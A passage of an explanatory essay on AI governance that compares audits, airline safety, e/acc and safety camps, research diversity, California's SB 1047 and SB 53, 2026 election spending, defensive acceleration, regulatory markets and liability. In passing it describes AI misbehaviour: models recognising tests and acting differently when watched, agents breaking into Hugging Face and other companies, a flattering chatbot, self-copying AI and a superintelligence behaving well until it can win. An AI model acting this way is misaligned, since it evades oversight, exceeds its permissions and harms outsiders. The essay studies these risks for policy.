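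The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary). The improvement came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants under the old system reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The plants' response also depended on the regulator's power to penalize them. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

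A clinic that hired its own auditor to test an AI model would avoid the conflict of interest in Gujarat, because the clinic would want the truth. But a thousand clinics each paying to test the same model would be wasteful. It would be cheaper for the developer to commission one audit and show it to all of them, but then the auditor's income would depend on the company it is judging. Rating agencies work this way. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

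### When everyone can see the crash

If competition can make any industry careful, it should be the airline industry, because an airline can't hide a crash, and the airline and its customers bear most of the harm. A crash kills passengers and crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and frightens future customers, but it usually hurts few people on the ground.

In 1978 the United States began to let airlines choose their own fares and routes. The rate of fatal accidents continued its long decline, although some people had feared that price competition would lead airlines to neglect maintenance. However, Congress had kept safety regulation in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots, and independent investigators went on publishing the causes of accidents so that every airline could learn from them. Aircraft also improved over the same period.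 The record therefore shows that airlines can compete hard on price and remain safe under a strong regulator, but it doesn't show how safe they would have been without one.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of how competition can harm safety. Boeing decided in 2011 to update the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of the A320. Airlines wanted a plane that their existing pilots could fly without expensive simulator training, and Boeing set out to provide one. It added software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and did not mention it in the pilots' manual. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

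The crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, and American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. Few companies have had a stronger financial reason to avoid an accident. But the airlines could compare fuel and training costs before ordering, and they couldn't see the danger in the software. The FAA had also delegated much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees, who were even closer to the company than Gujarat's auditors were to the factories.

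### How does AI compare?

Customers can easily see whether an AI model's code runs, just as NHS buyers could easily see waiting times. Security holes and slightly bad medical advice are more like hospital death rates in the 1990s, because somebody has to collect the figures before buyers can act on them. Collecting figures is feasible for common failures. The 162 hospitals that Gaynor and colleagues studied discharged about 11 million patients a year, enough to reveal differences in death rates. No such figures exist for a catastrophe that has never happened, so customers and regulators have to rely on tests.

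AI tests also share a weakness with the audits in Gujarat. The factories knew when auditors were coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day. The engineers who rechecked the readings avoided this problem by arriving unannounced, but an AI model may recognise even an unannounced test from its questions.

Some AI customers, such as a clinic that needs correct doses, resemble the patients. Others, such as the restaurant owner who wants fake reviews, resemble the motorists and will leave a model that refuses for one that agrees. The New York results suggest that new developers with few customers would be the most tempted to agree to such requests, and that a handful of competitors is enough to create the pressure. But large AI companies may feel it less than garages do, because most motorists just want to pass their emissions test, whereas most chatbot users rarely ask for anything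 the chatbot should refuse. A developer can therefore turn away dishonest customers without losing much business, unless its safeguards also annoy honest ones.

AI changes faster than any of these industries. The rating agencies' decline showed up in data covering more than a decade, and the experiment in Gujarat took two years. AI companies often replace their leading models within months, so a model may be gone before anyone has measured the harm it did. But developers can also fix software quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas airlines waited well over a year for a corrected 737 MAX.

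Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew who owned every plane, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. The damage from a plane crash is also limited to one aircraft and whatever it hits, and investigators can find the fault before the other planes fly again. An AI system that copied itself onto other people's computers might keep doing damage while investigators looked for the fault.

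## Does a clash of approaches find better answers?

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said that the best balance between central and decentralised control is "somewhere in the middle", and that he helped start e/acc because he thought that balance was lacking. He thought he would support AI safety himself if nobody were working on it. He admitted that e/acc was trying to polarise the technology industry, but said the purpose was to "have a conversation and find an optimum together".

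Some of his other remarks, though, sound more like a plan to win than a search for balance. He called the opposing view a "mind virus" and wanted so many variants of e/acc that the movement would be hard to stop.

An extreme position can also move a compromise without improving it. Suppose policies range from 0 (no caution at all) to 100 (a complete ban), the best policy is 60, and lawmakers always settle halfway between the two camps. If accelerationists ask for 40 and safety advocates ask for 80, lawmakers choose the best policy. If the accelerationists then ask for 0 to strengthen their bargaining position, lawmakers settle on 40. The safety advocates can respond by asking for 100, but that only brings the result back to 50. A clash between the camps finds better answers only if they discover something by arguing.

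### Why Mill wanted opponents

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of disagreement in *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion that most people reject may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even if the accepted view is completely right, people who never have to defend it forget the reasons for it. Mill thought politics needs both a party of order and a party of progress, because each keeps the other "within the limits of reason and sanity". Safety-first advocates and accelerationists fit these roles fairly well.

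But Mill thought free discussion often made partisans more stubborn, and that the benefit went to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". On this view, the clash can be useful even if Verdon and Yudkowsky never agree, as long as other people hear both sides and can judge between them.

### Dividing up the research

Disagreement can also help by keeping people working on different ideas. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so every chemist uses them. They never find the answer, because only the models would have worked. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

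Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory, which geologists later accepted.

A version of Kitcher's model shows how much a group can gain. Suppose 100 researchers are looking for a way to align powerful AI and have two independent methods. If n researchers work on the first method, it succeeds with probability 0.6·(1 − exp(−n/20)). The second is half as promising, so its probability with n researchers is 0.3·(1 − exp(−n/20)). The first few researchers on each method help most, and adding more cannot raise the chance of success above 60% for the first or 30% for the second.

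| Researchers on the first and second methods | First method works | Second method works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| 80 and 20 | 58.9% | 19.0% | 66.7% |
| 60 and 40 | 57.0% | 25.9% | 68.2% |
| 40 and 60 | 51.9% | 28.5% | 65.6% |
| 0 and 100 | 0% | 29.8% | 29.8% |

Moving 40 people from the first method to the second lowers the first method's chance of success by only 2.6 percentage points, because it already had more people than it could use well. The move gives the second method a 25.9% chance of success. The chance that both methods fail is then 0.430 × 0.741, or about 31.8%, so the group succeeds 68.2% of the time, which is about the best it can do.

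A small group should not divide its effort in this way. With ten researchers, putting everyone on the first method gives a 23.6% chance of success, while a split of six and four gives 20.1%. Concentration is also better if a method needs many people before it produces anything. *The simple economics of research portfolios* makes this exception to its general case for parallel projects. Kitcher points out that a lone researcher who switches to such a method achieves nothing, but the head of a laboratory can move a whole team at once.

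The methods must also be able to fail separately. Suppose both rely on people recognising when an AI is behaving badly, and the second can work only if the first does. The 60/40 split then succeeds only 57.0% of the time, which is worse than putting everyone on the first method.

### Why would anyone choose the worse method?

Selfish researchers may divide themselves between methods quite well. Kitcher supposes that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some people will then prefer the less promising method because they share it with fewer rivals. In the example with 100 researchers, suppose a coin toss decides which group gets the prize if both methods work. Researchers will leave the first method until 80 are on it and 20 are on the second. The group will then succeed 66.7% of the time, so ambition alone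 produces most of the possible gain from dividing up.

Science already has a prize of this kind, since the first person to make a discovery gets most of the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argues that this rule divides research effort especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Accelerationists could make a similar argument about profit, which may lead a start-up to try a method that the large laboratories have neglected.

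Real prizes are less exclusive than those in Kitcher's model. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped* describes an analysis of more than 1,600 races between teams of scientists, in which second-place papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. The losing teams still kept most of the credit, so they had less reason to avoid a crowded method than the model suggests.

*Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that rewarding only the first discovery also discourages people from checking it. In alignment, a researcher will probably get more recognition for announcing a new safety technique than for spending a year confirming that it works. This could be a serious problem, because developers may rely on a faulty technique until something goes wrong.

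### How long should a disagreement last?

Groups can also abandon a good idea because of early bad luck. In 1954 a doctor examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in them. Most researchers concluded that bacteria could not cause stomach ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that they often do, and later won a Nobel Prize.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) uses this case to introduce a mathematical model in which scientists choose between two methods without knowing how often each one works. They try the one that looks better and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. If everyone sees every result, a few unlucky results can lead them all to drop the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show their mistake.

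Limiting communication can prevent this, because some scientists never hear about the unlucky results. Giving the scientists strong opinions at the start also works, because it takes more evidence to change their minds. But doing both may keep them disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Zollman therefore recommends disagreement that lasts long enough to test each idea properly, but not forever.

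In the AI debate, many people in each camp seem to hold strong views, and they can easily spend most of their time reading their own side. Hostility may keep researchers from dropping an unpopular method too soon, but it can also keep them from giving up a method that has failed.

The case for limiting communication is weaker than the case for variety. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that limiting communication doesn't help under many settings of Zollman's model, although a period of diversity still tends to. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that methods of maintaining diversity can also delay agreement on a successful theory. They suggest that funders coordinate what scientists work on and that companies share more of their research. This could preserve variety without requiring anyone to be stubborn or badly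 informed.

### When the worst attempt decides the result

So far, a failed method has only wasted the researchers' time. Now suppose that pursuing the second method brings an independent risk of an irreversible disaster, and that a disaster is exactly as bad as finding no answer. The 60/40 split is better than putting everyone on the first method only if this risk is below about 12.6%, because 68.2% × (1 − 0.126) is about 59.6%.

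A disaster could be much worse than finding no answer, so even a fairly small risk of one can cancel the benefit of trying a second method. If finding an answer is worth 1, finding none 0 and a disaster −10, the split is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.8%.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the underlying difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). If several air-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everybody, so only the best shot matters. Economists call this a best-shot problem. They call it a weakest-link problem when the people on a low island each build a section of the sea wall, because the water comes in over the lowest section.

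Diversity of approaches helps alignment research more reliably than it helps deployment. Research is mostly a best-shot problem, because other developers can copy one good technique even if fifty others fail. Deployment is closer to a weakest-link problem when models are dangerous, because one careless release can harm everyone.

Independent judgement can make a dangerous release more likely. Suppose any of ten developers could release an unsafe model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they all rely on one such judgement, the chance of a release is 10%. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 65%.

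*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls this problem the unilateralist's curse and suggests that sufficiently rational developers could correct for it without talking to one another. A sensible bidder at an auction lowers her bid because she knows that the winner is often the person who overestimated the prize the most. A developer who wants to release something that every competitor has held back could be more cautious for the same reason. Commercial pressure works against this caution, since being the only one to release a product can be very profitable.

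The line between research and deployment isn't always clear. Research can harm outsiders too, as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. And a research success protects everybody only if every developer with a dangerous model uses it, which is again a weakest-link problem. Deployment, in turn, can have best-shot features. One company's tool for finding and repairing security holes can protect many people who never bought it.

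### Sceptics and worriers try to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether careful argument could reduce disagreement about AI risk. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists, as were two of the sceptics. The other nine sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and discussing them online and in video calls.

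| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
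| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the worried participants lowered their estimates. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap stayed so large.

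The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Severe harm in the table includes extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics thought such harm was fairly likely within a thousand years, but they expected it much later than the worried participants did. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants gave more weight to such arguments and compared AI to the arrival of humans, which often led to the extinction of other large animals.

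Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being switched off. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics were mostly waiting for evidence of power-seeking AI or new lethal technologies, while the worried participants were more interested in how alignment research went.

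Agents that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 showed sceptics one kind of dangerous behaviour, although the METR question was about something more serious. Another informative question was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds, which suggests people in both groups partly follow those they trust.

This is weak evidence that opponents will find the best answer together, but the project did show where they disagree and what might reduce the disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had worked with their opponents, found similarly mixed results. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scientists can often find this out by running an experiment together,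 whereas the AI forecasters would have to wait years.

The project was small, and its sceptics were not necessarily accelerationists. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% may still want strict rules, because 0.12% of eight billion people is almost ten million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for work on AI risk, funded the project, and its staff helped find the worried participants.

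Mill's bystanders may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. People who had known least about the subject changed their views the most.

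But a change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement. The audience ended the event at 70%, while most superforecasters were still far below 1% after weeks of work, although the two groups answered different questions. The audience also chose to attend, and the survey can't separate the effect of the talk from that of the conversation. Whether onlookers benefit from the clash depends partly on who speaks to them and for how long.

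### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is a clearer example of how the clash affects laws. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or similarly severe harm, and the state could have sued them if they broke the rules.

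Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after lawmakers made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The amendments removed a proposed new state agency and made it harder for the state to sue before any harm happened. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

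Newsom argued that the bill concentrated on the largest models even though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to its strict standards for even basic uses of a large model. He then sought advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more openness from developers, reports of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers and some outside checking.

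Wiener used many of these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. Large frontier developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and explain how they assessed a new model before releasing it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. Each violation carries a fine of up to one million dollars. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or the ability to shut a model down, and it doesn't forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model.

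People who think the clash helps can point out that SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't. Opponents of SB 1047 forced its supporters to look for rules that more people would accept, and one of the bill's critics helped design them. Published safety plans also give outsiders evidence that might show whether California needs stricter rules.

However, SB 53 doesn't fix the main problem Newsom identified. It still concentrates on the largest developers, and it narrows the group further by applying most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of its requirements had a counterpart in SB 1047, but it left out that bill's harder duties. The result looks like a compromise. It may be a good one, especially if the audits would have been unreliable, but it doesn't show that the two sides found a better way to prevent disasters.

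### Money in the 2026 elections

The fight over AI rules became more expensive in the November 2026 congressional elections. Brockman, Andreessen, Horowitz and others funded a network of political committees called Leading the Future, which wanted a single, light set of national rules. A rival network, Public First, wanted stricter oversight. Its main group raised 80 million dollars, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

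| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. The network's higher success rate proves little, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. It spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Republicans normally win easily. Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had designed a major AI law in Colorado.

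The largest direct fight was in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's law on frontier AI, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. But his defeat mobilised safety advocates. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, although he had given the same amount earlier in the year.

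Voters heard little of the argument about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Leading the Future planned advertisements about subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI. Advertisements that leave out the debate give Mill's bystanders no chance to learn from it.

Both networks also spent much of their money before most people voted. They put 50.7 million dollars into primaries, according to an Intercept analysis of election records reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

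Donations didn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's successful campaign for governor of Florida, but he then backed state AI rules that the network's donors opposed. Public opinion may have mattered more than either network. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Accelerationists also need less strength than the safety-first side to get what they want from Congress. As NDTV Profit points out, a national law must pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, so blocking one is much easier than passing it. Leading the Future's spokesman similarly said that regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. Two equally strong research teams can both test their methods, but when two political camps are equally strong, usually nothing changes, which here favours the accelerationists.

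### Could each camp be helping the other?

People in the debate sometimes suggest, half-jokingly, that each camp would get further by copying the other's tactics. An accelerationist who fights every safety rule makes a visible disaster more likely, and a disaster could turn the public against AI for decades. The usual comparison is with nuclear power, which has caused far fewer deaths than fossil fuels per unit of energy but suffered lasting damage from the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. On this argument, accelerationists should accept moderate rules now to avoid much harsher ones later.

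Conversely, by preventing small accidents, safety advocates may remove the warnings that would persuade people to stop before a large one. This argument resembles Cappelen and colleagues' example of the climber's chalk.

The advice to accelerationists is the more convincing of the two. After the break-ins of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, so accidents had already slowed development somewhat. But the White House responded with a voluntary accord, which suggests that an accident has to be much worse before it brings strict rules. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because reactors were held back partly by high building costs. And while accidents slowed civilian nuclear power, countries kept building nuclear weapons, so an AI disaster might stop a chatbot company's work without stopping military work on AI.

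Safety advocates think letting small accidents happen would be a terrible gamble. Real people would suffer, and nobody can be sure that an accident will stay small or that the public will draw the right lesson from it. Leading the Future couldn't predict how people would react even to its victory over one candidate in a New York primary. Governments might also respond to an accident by taking control of the technology and developing it faster in secret.

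## How could competition and oversight be combined?

Someone who accepts the criticisms of both camps might want many rival developers as well as some protection for people who aren't their customers. The specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought AI's users and the general public were the most exposed to its risks, while developers and governance bodies such as regulators had the most responsibility for reducing them. Several proposals try to correct this mismatch between responsibility and exposure without putting one authority in charge of AI.

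### Speeding up defence

According to Big Think, Buterin coined the term "d/acc" in a 2023 essay responding to Andreessen's manifesto. His sequel, *d/acc* (2025), expands the term as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that protective technologies should advance faster than others, provided they don't also give a central authority more power.

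He thinks a free society depends on defence being easier than attack, so that many independent groups can live side by side. Otherwise they fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a protector who never gives the power back. He objects to e/acc because, although giving everyone powerful AI might prevent the dictatorship that accelerationists fear most, constant attacks could still produce a different one.

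He objects to central control because central authorities make mistakes too. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

Buterin illustrates his alternative with an imagined pandemic in 2042 that disappears within about two months. Buildings filter their air, pocket devices detect the virus, and about 60% of people put on a mask or stay at home in response to a test result. As a made-up example of how such measures combine, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, but 60% of infected people now infect nobody. The average falls to 1.2, but the outbreak still grows. If air filters also halve transmission, the average falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. These measures work even if nobody knows who released the virus or trusts a government to find them.

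Buterin applies the same reasoning to an AI that tries to take over the world. Such an AI could break into computers, spread an engineered disease, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He therefore wants better computer security, protection against disease, and tools for judging information. These defences would also help against human attackers, so they are worth having even if the sceptics are right about AI.

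Protective technologies can be hard to fund. An air filter also protects people in the room who didn't pay for it, and a company can't easily charge for vaccine instructions that it gives away. Buterin accepts that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder, and he wants new ways to fund such projects. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two software projects contributed more to a third. Anyone can enter an AI model that estimates the remaining answers, and the scheme combines the models to best match the jurors' answers.

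He prefers small questions because people are bad at answering large ones. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 of them. But deep funding only divides money that somebody has already provided, so it doesn't solve the older problem that people can benefit from a defence without contributing to it.

### Is attack easier than defence?

A defender has to deal with every weakness, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a program has 100 security holes and its maker repairs 90. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the maker repairs 99, the attacker's chance falls to 20%. In such a case, repairs may achieve little until nearly all the holes are fixed. An AI that finds security holes also helps both attackers and defenders.

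Defenders have some advantages, though. A software company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every customer. Buterin hopes for further advantages from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof can rule out a whole class of errors, so developers don't have to find them one at a time.

Biological threats are harder to counter than cyberattacks. A software fix can reach millions of computers overnight, but even in Buterin's story the instructions for a new vaccine take weeks to appear, and people still have to make and inject it. This delay is a good reason to invest in air filters, which don't depend on knowing which virus is coming.

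Defence may therefore be able to win in some fields but not in others. Defensive acceleration aims to shift the balance towards defence, so defence doesn't have to be easier today, but the research does have to succeed in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Where the research fails, Buterin's own argument implies that spreading powerful technology widely is dangerous.

### What if there isn't enough time?

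The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety advocates. They said his plan might work if strong AI were fifty years away, but it could be three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. Defenses such as air filters and proofs would then arrive too late, they argued, so governments would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up the protective kind.

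He took this seriously enough to ask which rules he would support if the risk were high and time were short. He disagreed with those who called SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, a threat to open source, but he thought it relied too much on the cost of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's threshold of $100 million. His first choice was liability. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years.

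In one version of this "soft pause", each industrial AI chip would contain a lock that stopped it from running unless it received a signature from each of three international bodies every week. At least one of these bodies would have no connection to the military. Any of them could halt the chips by withholding its signature. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not shut down only one company's chips. Laptops and other consumer devices would not need the lock.

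This design partly addresses the worry about who controls the regulator, because officials who can only close all laboratories at once cannot single out an enemy and have little to gain from abusing the power. But a switch that can stop most of the world's AI fits poorly with decentralisation, and attackers would have a strong motive to capture it. Governments would also have to agree on the three bodies, and chips made before the agreement would not have the lock.

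Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer at one time will probably run on a laptop about five years later. The pause would only give people more time to build the defences.

Buterin and Verdon debated their positions in March 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. Both want powerful AI in many hands and favour open models, and they also discussed open hardware and AI that runs on people's own machines. But Buterin is warier of military power. Unchained reports that his 2023 essay criticised accelerationists' enthusiasm for military technology because it rests on the assumption that the strongest power will reliably be on the right side.

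Buterin and Verdon disagreed about slowing AI down. According to Coinlive, Buterin said that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay would be worthwhile, though a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable, and he doubted that humanity could choose the slower path. Verdon has long thought that a government with the power to slow AI is more dangerous than the AI itself.

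By the rough figures used earlier for the harm from delay, Buterin's four-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one percentage point. His four-hundred-year delay would have to lower that chance by a hundred points for the benefit to equal the harm, which is possible only if extinction were otherwise certain. An accelerationist could accept these figures and still reject the four-year delay, because they leave out the risk that whoever imposes the delay never gives up the power to do so.

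### Regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want some of the competition to be among regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them fast enough. Self-regulation is quicker, but companies aren't accountable to voters.

Under their proposal, a government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of dangerous errors by AI medical assistants. It then licenses private regulators and requires every company it covers to hire one. The private regulators decide how to reach the target, and they compete to do so well and cheaply. One might test models on thousands of invented patients, while another might monitor the assistants in real clinics. The government checks whether the regulators' clients meet the target, and it can take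 away the licence of a regulator whose clients don't.

This lets elected officials choose the goals, as safety-first advocates want, and uses the market to discover methods, as Verdon wants. A small developer could also look for a regulator whose methods cost less than those designed for a company like Google.

But a company might look for the most lenient regulator, much as motorists in New York did with garages and borrowers may have done with rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the private regulators closely. That is a smaller task than regulating AI directly, because the government has to judge perhaps a dozen regulators by their results.

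*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to compare ways of paying regulators. In the model, rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour is a poor incentive, because companies learn how closely their regulator is checking and behave better when it checks more closely. A regulator that invests in good tests therefore catches fewer offenders and earns less. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

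Judging regulators by results is harder when the bad result is a rare disaster. Suppose a private regulator has five clients, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The first catastrophe would take about twenty years on average, and until then the regulator's record would look the same as that of one whose clients were perfectly safe. The government would have to judge the regulator's tests instead, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without. Regulatory markets therefore suit frequent, measurable harms much better than catastrophes.

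An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed a similar but voluntary system. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. Developers who chose to get a certificate could use it as a defence if they were sued over an injury or property damage. Lawmakers amended the bill before it became law in September 2026, so the law's requirements may differ from this early version.

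Hadfield and Clark would compel companies to use a private regulator, whereas the early version of SB 813 would have rewarded companies that used one with protection from lawsuits. This could attract developers without a new mandate, but it weakens liability as a safeguard. In the earlier liability example, halving the share of the harm that a firm expected to pay doubled the risk of an accident. A certificate with the same effect on liability would have to halve the risk to leave outsiders no worse off. That might be a good exchange if certifiers are strict, but a developer who mainly wants the legal defence has a reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

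AB 1405, another California bill that became law that month, concerns AI auditors. In its 2025 version, anyone who carried out an AI audit required by state law would have to enrol with a state agency, and members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. This resembles the licensing part of a regulatory market, but unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, it sets no target for developers. Enrolment is also little evidence of the quality of an auditor's work.

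### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, whoever causes a harm pays for it even if nobody can prove carelessness. The family of the patient who received a fatal dose from the clinic's assistant would still have to show that the assistant caused the death, but they would no longer need to find the faulty design decision in the developer's records. Compulsory insurance helps when a start-up can't pay for the damage it does.

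Lawmakers must then decide who is liable. Buterin would start with users, because they choose how to use an AI, and users who might have to pay damages will prefer tools that do what they ask. He accepts that many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider making companies liable if they develop models or offer them as a service.

Buterin also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable. The owner of a badly protected data centre would pay part of the cost if an AI took it over and used it to cause a disaster. Owners can often prevent break-ins more cheaply than anyone else, though the rule seems harsh because they are also victims. Liability would give every company that runs important computers a reason to adopt the defences Buterin wants, and would offer some protection against AI systems whose makers are anonymous or abroad.

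The usual objection to relying on liability and insurance is that no insurer could cover the worst disasters and no court would be left to award damages after human extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil offers a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that courts add punitive damages, payments beyond the victims' losses, when an ordinary accident shows that the developer also risked a much larger one.

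Suppose a type of failure usually does $50 million of harm, but about one in a hundred does $20 billion, far more than the developer owns. These rare cases add about $200 million to the average harm per failure. If courts add $200 million to the damages for each ordinary failure, the developer pays $250 million in total and has roughly the right incentive to prevent both kinds. An insurer can also cover a $250 million claim more easily than a $20 billion one.

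Weil's method works only if small failures come first and have the same causes as large ones. Someone like Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligence to behave well until it can win, would say that the most important failure would come without such warning. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a careful developer could have to pay damages because a jury overestimated the risk.

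Nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance can work and what its limits are. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care how safe the others are, and a similar fund might lead frontier AI developers to monitor one another. But the Act limits the operators' liability to that total. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, so outsiders or taxpayers could still bear most of the cost of a very bad accident.

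Compulsory insurance can also act as a licence, because a developer can't legally release a model that no insurer will cover. Safety-first advocates may welcome that, since an insurer would refuse for commercial rather than political reasons. Accelerationists have some reason to worry, because several insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Buterin also warns against putting liability everywhere, because people without lawyers need some freedom to experiment.

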